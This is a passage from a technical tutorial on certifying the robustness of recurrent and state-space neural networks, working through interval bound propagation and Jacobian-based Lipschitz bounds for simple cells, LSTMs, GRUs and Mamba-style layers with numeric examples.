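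The improvement over RecurJac is large, but the constants for the deeper networks are too big for most certificates. With a constant of 1.05 million, a change of 0.001 in every input number could move a score by as much as 1,050. A minute of branch and bound reduced the constant from 688 to 397 for the first network, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 for the second.

Which bound is tightest also depends on the size of the region. For a three-layer network with 64 units per layer and 16 inputs, RecurJac and the linear method both gave the exact value, 15.49, at a radius of 0.01. At a radius of 0.2, RecurJac gave 65.28 and the linear method 40.34, both above the norm product of 33.02. Since all these bounds are sound, one can compute several and keep the smallest.

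Bounds on individual entries of the Jacobian also allow the monotonicity proofs described earlier. Shi and colleagues tested a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. They proved that its score rises with hours worked per week for 98 of 100 people, and with age for 40. The bounds from RecurJac were tight enough to prove this for 95 people for hours worked and 32 for age.

### Norm products and semidefinite programming

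The standard global bound, the product of the layers' norms, takes almost no time to compute. In the example, the largest row sums of the three matrices are 1, 5 and 2, so the product is 10. With Euclidean norms, the product is loose partly because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes SeqLip, a refinement that takes this alignment into account.

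Local information can also improve the product. A unit with slope 0 throughout the region contributes nothing to the Jacobian, so the product can omit its weights. If x lies in [0.1, 0.2] in the example, q₁ is always off, and removing it reduces the product from 10 to 5. The interval Jacobian is exactly 3 on this region. Huang and colleagues (2021) cap each ReLU at a trainable upper limit, which creates a second range where the slope is 0. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), the cap tightens the local bound and improves certified robustness.

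LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant without computing a Jacobian. It compares two arbitrary inputs. If a unit's slope always lies between 0 and 1, and its pre-activation differs by a between the two inputs, its output differs by some b with b² ≤ ab. LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative weight and adds them up to prove that

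‖change in output‖² ≤ ‖change in input‖² / F.

A semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, searches for the weights that give the largest F. The Lipschitz constant is then at most 1/√F. The method accounts for how consecutive layers interact, which a norm product does not, but it becomes very slow for deep networks. In tests by Shi and colleagues, it took 10 seconds for a two-layer network with 32 units per layer and about 30 minutes for an eight-layer one.

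Several later methods reduce this computation. Xu and Sivaranjani's 2024 decomposition, ECLipsE, replaces the single large matrix condition with a sequence of small ones, as they describe in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025). Its computation grows linearly with the number of layers, and a faster variant solves each small problem with a formula. Both versions give global constants. The 2025 method adds local information by computing a separate slope range for each unit and narrowing it layer by layer. As the region shrinks, its bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre.

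### What changes in a recurrent network

All of this applies in principle to an unrolled recurrent network, but four differences affect how well it works.

**Inputs enter at every step.** A feedforward network receives all its uncertainty at the first layer. In a recurrent network, each step can add a new perturbed input, so the state box may widen even if the cell itself shrinks differences. The Jacobian also has one block of columns per time step. For the simple cell with output matrix V, the block for xₜ is

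V D_T W D_{T−1} W ⋯ D_{t+1} W Dₜ U.

A single backward pass produces all the blocks, since the one for each step is the running product multiplied by DₜU.

A recurrent network reuses the same weight matrix W at every time step, so the norm product contains the norm of W once for each step back in time, which causes the compounding described earlier. Methods for feedforward networks treat each copy of W as a separate layer, but a proof about the recurrent cell itself can sometimes cover every sequence length.

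**Gates multiply two uncertain quantities.** In the feedforward formula, the Jacobian depends on the region only through the activation slopes. The derivative of a gate a times a vector entry b is a′b + ab′, so it also depends on the values of a and b, which are both functions of the same inputs. RecurJac assumes that activation slopes are never negative, but a cell-state value can have either sign, so RecurJac's rule for choosing the worst slope does not carry over directly. Linear relaxations of gated cells must bound these products as functions of two variables.

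**Depth equals sequence length.** A 20-word sentence unrolls into at least 20 layers, while most of the networks above have fewer than ten. Shi and colleagues varied the depth of a network with 32 units per layer and 16 inputs:

| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 29.25 | 36.99 | 180.87 |
| RecurJac | 15.45 | 13.95 | 195.16 |
| Linear bounds | 16.00 | 13.24 | 35.64 |
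| Linear bounds with branch and bound | 15.42 | 12.36 | 30.32 |
| Exact value | 15.42 | 12.32 | not found in 1,000 s |

With two layers, RecurJac was within 0.2% of the exact value and slightly tighter than linear bounds without branching. With eight layers, it was looser than the norm product, which uses no information about the region. The recursion can also multiply the work of a layer-by-layer method by the number of layers, so doubling the length of a sequence can quadruple the computing time.

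## Bounding the hidden states of a recurrent network

IBP bounds the hidden states by carrying a box from step to step instead of a single vector. It starts with a box for h₀ and takes in one input box per step. An input that cannot change has a radius of 0, so the same program handles a perturbation of one time step, one sensor or the whole sequence.

### The simple cell

Let the box for hₜ₋₁ have centre c and radius r, and let the box for xₜ have centre cₓ and radius rₓ. One step of the cell hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b) then takes four operations:

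1. Compute the centre of the pre-activation, Wc + Ucₓ + b, and its radius, |W|r + |U|rₓ.
2. Subtract the radius from the centre to get the lower bound, and add it to get the upper bound.
3. Apply φ to both bounds. This gives the box for hₜ.
4. Take half the sum of the two ends as the new c and half their difference as the new r.

The pre-activation radius is computed with |W| because moving state coordinate j by up to rⱼ in either direction changes pre-activation i by up to |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, whatever the sign of the weight. For example, with weights of 0.6 and −0.4, state radii of 0.1 and 0.2 give a pre-activation radius of 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14.

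In a stack of recurrent layers, the box for one layer's hidden state is the input box of the next layer at the same step.

### A two-step example

Take hₜ = tanh(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with h₀ = 0. Both inputs are 0.5, and each may move by up to 0.1.

| Step | Pre-activation, centre ± radius | Pre-activation interval | Box for hₜ | hₜ without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.380, 0.537] | 0.462 |
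| 2 | 0.729 ± 0.139 | [0.590, 0.869] | [0.530, 0.701] | 0.624 |

No allowed perturbation lowers h₂ by more than 0.094 or raises it by more than 0.077. Setting every radius to 0 should reproduce the last column, which is a quick way to test a program.

The box for h₁ is centred on 0.4585, slightly below the unperturbed value, because tanh flattens as its input grows. Applying tanh to the centre of its input interval and multiplying the radius by the slope there, 0.786, would give an unsound box, [0.383, 0.541], because h₁ can be as low as 0.380.

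The boxes in the table are exact because every operation in this cell is increasing in every input. The inputs (0.4, 0.4) produce both lower bounds, and (0.6, 0.6) produce both upper bounds. The argument extends to many hidden units if W and U have no negative entries, because one choice of inputs then minimises every unit at once. Xie and Alanwar identify this as the comparison principle for monotone systems, which they trace to a 1927 paper by Müller. With mixed signs, one unit may reach its maximum only when another is at its minimum, in which case the box also contains combinations of values that never occur.

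### The LSTM

At each step, an LSTM computes an input gate i, a forget gate f, an output gate o and a candidate g, then updates its cell state s (often written c) and its hidden state h:

i = σ(Wᵢhₜ₋₁ + Uᵢxₜ + bᵢ)

f = σ(W_f hₜ₋₁ + U_f xₜ + b_f)

o = σ(Wₒhₜ₋₁ + Uₒxₜ + bₒ)

g = tanh(W_g hₜ₋₁ + U_g xₜ + b_g)

sₜ = f ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(sₜ)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

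The first four lines are simple cells, so the procedure above bounds them. The last two contain three products in which both factors are intervals: f ⊙ sₜ₋₁, i ⊙ g and o ⊙ tanh(sₜ). In general, such a product needs all four endpoint combinations. A gate is never negative, however, and multiplying by a nonnegative number preserves order. The lower bound therefore always uses the lower end of the other factor, and the upper bound its upper end. Only the choice of gate value depends on the sign. For a gate in [aˡᵒ, aʰⁱ] and another factor in [bˡᵒ, bʰⁱ], the corner rule is:

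| Other factor | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | aˡᵒbˡᵒ | aʰⁱbʰⁱ |
| Can have either sign | aʰⁱbˡᵒ | aʰⁱbʰⁱ |
| Never positive | aʰⁱbˡᵒ | aˡᵒbʰⁱ |

Suppose that for one hidden unit, f lies in [0.6, 0.8], the old cell state in [−0.5, 1], i in [0.4, 0.5], g in [0.2, 0.6] and o in [0.5, 0.7]. The step then runs as follows:

1. f times the old cell state lies in [0.8 × (−0.5), 0.8 × 1] = [−0.4, 0.8].
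2. i times g lies in [0.4 × 0.2, 0.5 × 0.6] = [0.08, 0.3].
3. The new cell state is their sum, [−0.32, 1.1].
4. Its tanh lies in [−0.310, 0.800].
5. Multiplying by o gives the new hidden state, [−0.217, 0.560].

Each product is exact for its two input intervals, but the resulting bounds are loose because all four vectors depend on the same hₜ₋₁ and xₜ. Suppose i = σ(p) and f = σ(−p) with p in [−1, 1], so that the two gates always add up to 1. If the old cell state and the candidate both equal 1, the new cell state is always 1. The interval pass gives [0.54, 1.46] because it allows both gates to be at their minimum or their maximum at once.

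*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) identifies this loss of correlation as a main reason earlier certificates for recurrent networks were loose. It replaces boxes with zonotopes, which keep linear relations between coordinates but take more computation.

### The GRU

A GRU computes an update gate z, a reset gate q and a candidate n, then its new hidden state:

z = σ(W_z hₜ₋₁ + U_z xₜ + b_z)

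q = σ(W_q hₜ₋₁ + U_q xₜ + b_q)

n = tanh(Uₙxₜ + bₙ + q ⊙ (Wₙhₜ₋₁ + dₙ))

hₜ = (1 − z) ⊙ n + z ⊙ hₜ₋₁

where dₙ is a second vector of constants. The pass bounds z and q as simple cells. For the candidate n, it bounds Wₙhₜ₋₁ + dₙ, multiplies by q with the corner rule, adds the interval for Uₙxₜ + bₙ and applies tanh to the ends. Some implementations multiply q into hₜ₋₁ before applying Wₙ, in which case the interval operations follow that order.

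The last line should be bounded as a single operation. Since z lies between 0 and 1, the new state is a weighted average of n and hₜ₋₁, also called a convex combination. It increases with both n and hₜ₋₁, and for fixed values of these it changes linearly with z. The extremes are therefore at endpoints:

- The upper bound uses the upper ends of n and hₜ₋₁. It takes the largest z if the upper end of hₜ₋₁ is the greater of the two, and the smallest z otherwise.
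- The lower bound uses the lower ends. It takes the largest z if the lower end of hₜ₋₁ is the smaller of the two, and the smallest z otherwise.

With z in [0.2, 0.8], n in [0.5, 0.6] and hₜ₋₁ in [0.4, 0.7], three ways of computing the update give very different boxes:

| Method | Box for hₜ | Width |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − z)n and zhₜ₋₁ as separate products | [0.18, 1.04] | 0.86 |
| n + z(hₜ₋₁ − n) | [0.34, 0.76] | 0.42 |
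| One convex combination | [0.42, 0.68] | 0.26 |

The first method combines a large 1 − z with a large z, and its upper bound of 1.04 exceeds both values being averaged. The second uses z only once but n twice. The third is exact for the three given intervals, but it does not account for the dependence among z, n and hₜ₋₁.

### Diagonal state-space layers

State-space layers start from a differential equation, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), and convert it into a recurrence. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, give the conversion for S4, an early layer of this kind. For a step size Δ, it is

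hₜ = (I − ½ΔA)⁻¹(I + ½ΔA) hₜ₋₁ + (I − ½ΔA)⁻¹ΔB xₜ

where I is the identity matrix. For a single coordinate with A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.1, this becomes hₜ = 0.905 hₜ₋₁ + 0.095 xₜ. Both matrices are fixed after training, so one linear map in centre-radius form bounds the state.

Xie and Alanwar tested three real diagonal layers, which differ in how they compute the decay a and the added term u in hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + u:

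| Layer | a | u |
|---|---|---|
| S4D-type | e^(−αΔ), fixed | xB |
| minGRU-type | 1 − σ(p) | σ(p)g |
| Mamba | e^(−αΔ) with Δ = log(1 + eᵖ) | ΔxB |

In the last two rows, p is a linear function of the layer's processed input x. minGRU's candidate g is also linear in x. The constant α is positive. B is fixed in the S4D-type layer, but Mamba computes it from x at every step.

The pass first bounds these coefficients. In both minGRU and Mamba, a decreases as p increases, so the lower bound on p gives the upper bound on a. Bounding Mamba's product xB requires all four combinations of endpoints, because both factors can be negative. Multiplying the result by Δ requires only the corner rule.

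Some of the operations that produce x need more care. SiLU, the function zσ(z), has a minimum of −0.278 near z = −1.278, so if the input interval contains that point, the output's lower bound must be −0.278. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so its input appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the interval pass treats them as independent. For a single positive number the result is always 1 (ignoring a small constant), but for an input in [1, 2] the interval pass gives [0.5, 2].

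Once a and u have boxes, with centres aᶜ and uᶜ and radii aʳ and uʳ, one step maps the state's centre c and radius r to

c′ = aᶜc + uᶜ

r′ = aʰⁱr + aʳ|c| + uʳ.

To see why this is sound, write the distance of the new state from its new centre as

ah + u − c′ = a(h − c) + (a − aᶜ)c + (u − uᶜ).

The first term is at most aʰⁱr in size, because a lies between 0 and aʰⁱ. The second is at most aʳ|c| and the third at most uʳ. The second bound grows with |c|, so uncertainty in the decay matters more when the state is far from zero.

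Suppose a lies in [0.8, 0.9], h in [1, 3] and u in [0.1, 0.3]. The centre-radius version gives c′ = 0.85 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.9 and r′ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the interval is [0.8, 3.0]. Applying the corner rule to ah and adding u gives the exact interval, [0.9, 3.0]. Xie and Alanwar prove that the centre-radius version always exceeds the exact radius by aʳ times the smaller of r and |c|, which is 0.05 here. The two radii are equal if the decay a is fixed.

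The excess is small for narrow boxes but can accumulate. If the decay ranges from 0.98 to 0.999 and the added term from 0.9 to 1.1, the centre-radius box eventually settles at about [−910, 1100] and the endpoint box at about [45, 1100]. Xie and Alanwar therefore use endpoints for sequences of a given length. They keep the centre-radius formula for certificates that cover unlimited repetition, where its limit has a closed form.

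Neither version accounts for a and u depending on the same p. In minGRU, the update (1 − σ(p))h + σ(p)g is also a convex combination. Its derivative with respect to the gate is g − h, which is zero once the state has settled at g. Xie and Alanwar's program bounds the two products separately, which replaces this derivative with |g| + |h|. The GRU rule above would avoid this overestimate.

Mamba has a similar problem but no equally simple remedy. When αΔ = 0.1 and the state has settled under constant inputs, separate bounds overstate the sensitivity to Δ by a factor of about 40, and this factor grows as the decay slows.

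The shared gate may help explain a large gap in their measurements on ordinarily trained two-layer text classifiers. For very small perturbations, they divided the margin lost under IBP by the margin loss that the true gradient predicts. This ratio was between 508 and 906 for the S4D-type networks, whose decay is fixed, and between 20,700 and 178,000 for Mamba and minGRU. They did not test whether the shared gate causes the difference.

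### Computation and memory

Most of the computation in the simple and gated cells is matrix multiplication. The interval pass doubles this work because it multiplies each weight matrix by a centre and the matrix of absolute weights by a radius. A program can compute the absolute values once, before the first step.

| Layer | Multiplications, ordinary step | Multiplications, interval step | Numbers carried forward |
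|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | d(d + k) | 2d(d + k) | 2d |
| GRU | 3d(d + k) | 6d(d + k) | 2d |
| LSTM | 4d(d + k) | 8d(d + k) | 4d |
| Diagonal update | d | 3d | 2d |

These counts exclude the elementwise products in the gated cells. In the last row, d is the number of state coordinates, and the count excludes computing a and u, which usually takes more work than the update itself.

Each step takes the same amount of work, so the total grows linearly with sequence length. If only the final output matters, the program can discard each box after using it, which keeps memory use constant. An LSTM with 64 units carries 256 numbers from one step to the next.

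Derivative bounds need more memory if they are computed with a backward pass, because it uses the intervals from every step. For a simple cell, storing the pre-activation intervals is enough. For an LSTM with d units, the program can store the intervals for the four pre-activations and the cell state, which takes 10d numbers per step. With 64 units and 1,000 steps, that is 640,000 numbers, or about 5 megabytes in double precision.

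### Intersecting with known ranges

If two intervals both contain a quantity, their intersection does too, so a program can keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. The hidden state of a tanh cell, an LSTM or a GRU always lies in [−1, 1] (for a GRU, provided it starts there), which suggests clipping every box to that range.

Clipping to [−1, 1] often changes nothing because the box is already inside that range. The endpoints of a tanh cell's box are values of tanh, and an LSTM's hidden box is the product of a gate and a tanh. A GRU's box also stays inside if the program bounds the update as one convex combination. If the program bounds the GRU's products separately, clipping helps slightly. In the earlier example, it reduces [0.18, 1.04] to [0.18, 1], while the exact interval is [0.42, 0.68].

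The benefit can be larger for minGRU, whose candidate g has no fixed range. The state starts at zero and is always a weighted average of 0 and the candidates so far, so it stays within the smallest interval containing them all. If g is always 1 and the gate can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, bounding the products separately makes the upper bound rise towards 4. Intersecting with the known range keeps it at 1.

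An LSTM's cell state has no range that holds for every network, but its weights and input range imply one. Let F be the largest value that the forget gate's pre-activation can take for hidden states in [−1, 1] and the allowed inputs. The forget gate is then at most σ(F), and each step adds at most 1 in absolute value. A cell state that starts at zero therefore stays within

±1/(1 − σ(F)) = ±(1 + e^F).

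For F = 3, this range is ±21.1. Interval bounds that start from zero already stay within it, so clipping them to the range does not tighten them. The range is useful when the starting state is unknown, because an LSTM then needs an initial box for its cell state as well as its hidden state.

### Bounding the margin directly

After the last step, the program has a box for the final hidden state with centre c and radius r. Suppose the predicted class has output weights v and constant β, and a rival has weights v′ and constant β′. Subtracting the weights before bounding gives the lower bound

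(v − v′) · c + β − β′ − |v − v′| · r.

Bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting replaces |v − v′| with |v| + |v′|, which is larger for every hidden unit whose output weights have the same sign for both classes and equal for the rest.

In the two-step example, let the scores be 2h₂ for the predicted class and h₂ + 0.5 for its rival. Their separate ranges, [1.06, 1.40] and [1.03, 1.20], overlap, so comparing them does not certify the prediction. Bounding the margin directly does, because h₂ − 0.5 lies in [0.03, 0.20] and is therefore always positive.

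When there are several rivals, the program forms one row of weight differences for each and bounds all the score differences in a single linear map. This takes almost no extra computation, but not every implementation does it. Xie and Alanwar subtract separate score bounds, so the ratios they report for IBP include an avoidable loss of tightness.

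## Bounding the first derivatives through time

The state boxes bound every pre-activation, and therefore the slope of every activation function, at every step. Multiplying these slope ranges by the weights along the unrolled network gives an interval for each entry of the Jacobian of the whole sequence.

### Slopes of tanh and the logistic function

The slopes are tanh′(z) = 1 − tanh²(z) and σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Both peak at zero, where they equal 1 and 0.25, and decrease symmetrically on either side. The earlier rule for the range of the tanh slope therefore also works for the logistic function, as Bouri and Saoud note.

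| Pre-activation | Slope of tanh | Slope of the logistic function |
|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | [0.712, 0.856] | [0.229, 0.240] |
| [−0.5, 1] | [0.420, 1] | [0.197, 0.25] |
| [−3, −2] | [0.010, 0.071] | [0.045, 0.105] |

In the middle row, checking only the endpoints would give a largest tanh slope of 0.786 instead of 1. Applying interval arithmetic to σ(1 − σ) is sound, but the bound is loose because σ occurs twice. On [−0.5, 1] it gives an upper bound of 0.455, nearly twice the true maximum.

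### A product of cell Jacobians

For the simple cell, let Dₜ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b). The Jacobian of one step is DₜW with respect to the previous hidden state and DₜU with respect to the current input.

An input at step τ affects hτ directly and every later state only through the state before it. The chain rule gives

∂h_τ/∂x_τ = D_τ U

∂hₜ/∂x_τ = DₜW · ∂hₜ₋₁/∂x_τ for t > τ.

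Applying the second line repeatedly up to the last step T gives the product stated earlier, without the output matrix V:

∂h_T/∂x_τ = (D_T W)(D_{T−1} W) ⋯ (D_{τ+1} W) D_τ U.

The derivative with respect to h₀ has a factor DW for each of the T steps and no U.

### The two-step example

The example cell hₜ = tanh(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) starts from zero, and both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6]. Its pre-activations lie in [0.4, 0.6] at step 1 and [0.590, 0.869] at step 2. Working back from h₂ gives:

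| Derivative of h₂ with respect to | Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | slope at step 2 | [0.509, 0.719] |
| h₁ | the row above × 0.5 | [0.255, 0.360] |
| x₁ | the row above × slope at step 1, [0.712, 0.856] | [0.181, 0.308] |

If the inputs can move independently, the Lipschitz constant is the sum of the upper ends for x₁ and x₂, which is 1.027. Using the global slope of 1 at both steps would give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Both lower ends are positive, so h₂ rises with each input.

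The constant 1.027 is exact. Both slopes are steepest when the inputs are smallest, so both derivatives reach their upper bounds at the lower corner of the box, (0.4, 0.4).

Suppose we want to certify that h₂ stays above 0.5. Without perturbation, h₂ is 0.6237, which leaves a margin of 0.1237. Dividing this margin by the Lipschitz constant, 1.027, gives 0.120, but the constant holds only for perturbations of up to 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1.

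Repeating the calculation on a box of radius 0.12 raises the constant to 1.063 and the certified radius to 0.116. This rule can certify a radius of at most about 0.117, while the true limit is 0.128. The state bounds alone would give the true limit, because IBP is exact for this cell.

### A negative recurrent weight

Changing the recurrent weight from 0.5 to −0.5 leaves the box for h₁ unchanged but moves the second pre-activation to [0.131, 0.410]. The derivative with respect to x₂ is then at most 0.983, and the derivative with respect to x₁ lies between −0.421 and −0.302. The Lipschitz constant is 0.983 + 0.421 = 1.403 after rounding.

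The true maximum is 1.367, again at (0.4, 0.4). The gap comes from the dependency problem, because x₁ affects both slopes. The slope at step 1 is largest when x₁ is 0.4, while the slope at step 2 is largest when x₁ is 0.6, because the larger h₁ brings the second pre-activation closer to zero. Interval arithmetic combines both extremes, although x₁ cannot take both values at once. RecurJac, the recursive method of Zhang and colleagues, would not close this gap if it used the same slope ranges.

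Keeping the signs of the derivatives is useful when the inputs move together. If a sensor offset shifts both readings by the same amount, its effect on h₂ depends on the signed sum of the two derivatives. This sum lies between 0.429 and 0.681, so the offset changes h₂ by less than half of what the constant 1.403 allows.

### Forward and backward accumulation

A program can multiply the factors in either order. Forward accumulation starts at the input with D_τU and multiplies by one cell Jacobian after another as the network runs. Backward accumulation is the backward pass described earlier, which starts with the output weights V and moves towards the first step.

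For d hidden units, k numbers per input, m outputs and T steps, the main differences are:

| | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications, ignoring the constant factor for intervals | mTd(d + k) | about ½T²d²k |
| With d = 64, k = 3, T = 100, m = 1 | 0.43 million | 61 million |
| What it stores | slope intervals for every step | one interval matrix per earlier input |
| When it can start | after the last step | at the first step |

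Backward accumulation takes far less work for a single margin because it carries only one row of derivatives. Forward accumulation makes sense when few input values may change and many outputs matter. If only one reading at step 1 is uncertain, carrying its column of derivatives forward takes about 0.41 million multiplications and bounds its effect on every later state.

The two orders can also give different intervals. Suppose an uncertain slope between 0.5 and 1 feeds two later units with known slopes of 1, and the output subtracts one unit from the other. Backward accumulation cancels the output weights before multiplying by the uncertain slope, so it correctly returns 0, while forward accumulation returns [0.5, 1] − [0.5, 1] = [−0.5, 0.5]. Forward accumulation is tighter when an input reaches a unit with an uncertain slope along two paths that cancel, because it returns 0 and backward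 accumulation does not. Both results are always sound, so a program can intersect them entry by entry.

Keeping only the largest absolute value of each entry simplifies the calculation and means the order in which the products are computed no longer matters, but it loses all cancellation between steps. For example, the recurrent matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) has a square with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), whose absolute row sums are 0.5. Replacing the entries with their absolute values before squaring gives 0.5 in every position and row sums of 1.

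Xie and Alanwar prove the corresponding result for state boxes with fixed linear transitions, where IBP multiplies the matrices' entrywise absolute values but the smallest possible box depends on the absolute value of their product. Signed derivative intervals recover the cancellation between positive and negative terms when the slopes are nearly known. The row sum is at most 0.525 if every slope between the two matrices lies in [0.9, 1], and at most 0.75 if the slopes can be anywhere in [0, 1].

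### The Jacobian of an LSTM cell

An LSTM cell has more terms because its gates multiply other uncertain quantities. Consider one hidden unit, and let y be one coordinate of xₜ or hₜ₋₁. Write pᵢ, p_f, pₒ and p_g for the unit's four pre-activations and wᵢ, w_f, wₒ and w_g for the weights with which y enters them. Differentiating the update of the cell state, sₜ = f sₜ₋₁ + i g, with the product rule gives

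∂sₜ/∂y = sₜ₋₁ σ′(p_f) w_f + g σ′(pᵢ) wᵢ + i tanh′(p_g) w_g.

The hidden state is hₜ = o tanh(sₜ), so

∂hₜ/∂y = tanh(sₜ) σ′(pₒ) wₒ + o tanh′(sₜ) ∂sₜ/∂y.

The old cell state sₜ₋₁ enters only through the term f sₜ₋₁. Each unit's sₜ therefore has derivative f with respect to its own sₜ₋₁, and its hₜ has derivative o tanh′(sₜ) f. Both derivatives are zero with respect to any other unit's sₜ₋₁.

Every quantity in these formulas either already has an interval or can be bounded using one. The LSTM unit from the previous section had f in [0.6, 0.8], sₜ₋₁ in [−0.5, 1], i in [0.4, 0.5], g in [0.2, 0.6], o in [0.5, 0.7] and sₜ in [−0.32, 1.1]. The slope of a gate with value a is a(1 − a), and the slope of the candidate is 1 − g². Suppose y has weights of 0.5 into the forget gate, −0.4 into the input gate, 1 into the candidate and 0.3 into the output gate.

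| Term | Factors | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | [−0.5, 1] × [0.16, 0.24] × 0.5 | [−0.060, 0.120] |
| Input gate | [0.2, 0.6] × [0.24, 0.25] × (−0.4) | [−0.060, −0.019] |
| Candidate | [0.4, 0.5] × [0.64, 0.96] × 1 | [0.256, 0.480] |
| ∂sₜ/∂y | sum of the three rows above | [0.136, 0.581] |
| Output gate | [−0.310, 0.800] × [0.21, 0.25] × 0.3 | [−0.023, 0.060] |
| Through the cell state | [0.5, 0.7] × [0.359, 1] × [0.136, 0.581] | [0.024, 0.407] |
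| ∂hₜ/∂y | sum of the two rows above | [0.001, 0.467] |

The slope of tanh at sₜ reaches 1 because the interval for sₜ contains zero. The final interval is barely positive, but this still proves that the unit's hidden state rises with y throughout the box.

### The growth bound matrix

Bouri and Saoud collect such bounds in what they call a growth bound matrix. For a function F on a domain X, this is any matrix M for which

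|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ at every point of X.

It has the same meaning as the matrix of absolute Jacobian bounds used earlier. In the example above, the entry for y is 0.467. Their appendix also uses the largest entry of M as a Lipschitz constant. This is valid when the input change is measured by the sum of its absolute coordinates, but not when it is measured by its largest absolute coordinate.

For an LSTM, their domain is a fixed box for the current word vector, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state. They bound the four pre-activations, then the slopes and the cell state, then each entry of the Jacobian of hₜ. They bound the cell state by taking its value at the centre of the domain and allowing it to change by up to a derivative bound times the size of the domain. The corner rule for gate products also gives a range for the cell state, and intersecting the two ranges may tighten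 the result.

Their formula for the derivative with respect to the old cell state gives o tanh′(sₜ) f for every pair of units, but this derivative is zero when the units differ. Replacing those zeros with positive values keeps the bound sound but loosens it. With 64 units, each row would contain 64 positive entries for the old cell state instead of one.

The matrix covers only one cell. In their experiments on bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sentence in both directions, Bouri and Saoud compute it for the last cell in each direction and use its entries as a penalty during training. This penalty limits how much the final hidden state depends on the last word read and on the two incoming states, but not how much it depends on earlier words.

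### Chaining LSTM cells

Growth bound matrices can be chained. If M bounds the derivatives of F, N bounds those of G, and G's domain contains every output of F, then NM bounds the derivatives of G(F(x)). To use this for an LSTM, the matrix for each step needs rows for the cell state as well as the hidden state:

| Derivative of | With respect to sₜ₋₁ | With respect to hₜ₋₁ |
|---|---|---|
| sₜ | f on the diagonal | three gate and candidate terms |
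| hₜ | o tanh′(sₜ) f on the diagonal | output-gate term, plus o tanh′(sₜ) times the entry above |

Bouri and Saoud's matrix contains only the bottom row of this table. Multiplying the hidden-state block by itself would miss every effect carried by the cell state. Suppose the gates and the candidate depend on the current input but not on the hidden state. The derivative of hₜ with respect to hₜ₋₁ is then zero, so the hidden-state product gives a derivative of zero for h₃ with respect to x₁. But x₁ changes s₁, and the forget gates carry the change forward. If both forget gates are 0.9, o tanh′(s₃) is 0.5 and ∂s₁/∂x₁ is 0.4, the true derivative of h₃ with respect to x₁ is 0.5 × 0.9² × 0.4 = 0.162.

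The box for step t must also contain every state that step t − 1 can produce, which the forward IBP pass guarantees. A single fixed domain for all steps is valid too if it contains every state that can occur, but it gives wider slope ranges.

A backward pass chains the cells while keeping the signs. Let α and β be row vectors of intervals for the derivatives of the final output with respect to hₜ and sₜ. At the last step, α contains the output weights and β is zero. Each step then runs as follows:

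1. Add α ⊙ o ⊙ tanh′(sₜ) to β, since sₜ also affects the output through hₜ.
2. Compute the derivatives with respect to the four pre-activations: α ⊙ tanh(sₜ) ⊙ σ′(pₒ) for the output gate, β ⊙ sₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ′(p_f) for the forget gate, β ⊙ g ⊙ σ′(pᵢ) for the input gate and β ⊙ i ⊙ tanh′(p_g) for the candidate.
3. Multiply each of them by its input weight matrix and add the results. This gives the Jacobian block for xₜ.
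4. Multiply each by its recurrent weight matrix instead and add the results to get α for step t − 1. The new β is β ⊙ f.

This is backpropagation through time, the standard way to compute gradients when training a recurrent network, with intervals in place of numbers. If the initial state may vary, the last α and β computed bound the derivatives with respect to h₀ and s₀.

### GRUs and state-space layers

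A GRU needs only one recursion because the hidden state is its only memory. Differentiating hₜ = (1 − z) ⊙ n + z ⊙ hₜ₋₁ gives

∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ = diag(z) + diag((hₜ₋₁ − n) ⊙ σ′(p_z)) W_z + diag(1 − z) ∂n/∂hₜ₋₁

where p_z is the update gate's pre-activation and diag places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. On the diagonal, the first and last terms form a weighted average of 1 and a derivative c of the candidate. If z lies in [0.2, 0.8] and c in [0.3, 0.5], treating the two terms separately gives [0.26, 1.2]. Bounding them as a convex combination gives [0.44, 0.9], which shows that this part of the derivative stays below 1.

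In a diagonal state-space layer such as Mamba, the decay aₜ does not depend on the state, so the derivative through time is a product of decays:

∂h_T/∂x_τ = a_T a_{T−1} ⋯ a_{τ+1} (h_{τ−1} ∂a_τ/∂x_τ + ∂u_τ/∂x_τ)

for each state coordinate and the layer's own input x. Since no decay is negative, the lower ends multiply to the lower end of the product and the upper ends to the upper end. Ten decays between 0.8 and 0.9 multiply to a number between 0.107 and 0.349.

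S4 is linear with fixed matrices, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere and needs no intervals. Bouri and Saoud's matrix for a single S4 cell contains the absolute values of the cell's constant derivatives. For a whole sequence, one should multiply the matrices before taking absolute values. In the earlier example with a decay of 0.905 and an input weight of 0.095, changing an input by one unit changes the state 20 steps later by 0.0129.

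### ReLU networks and bisection

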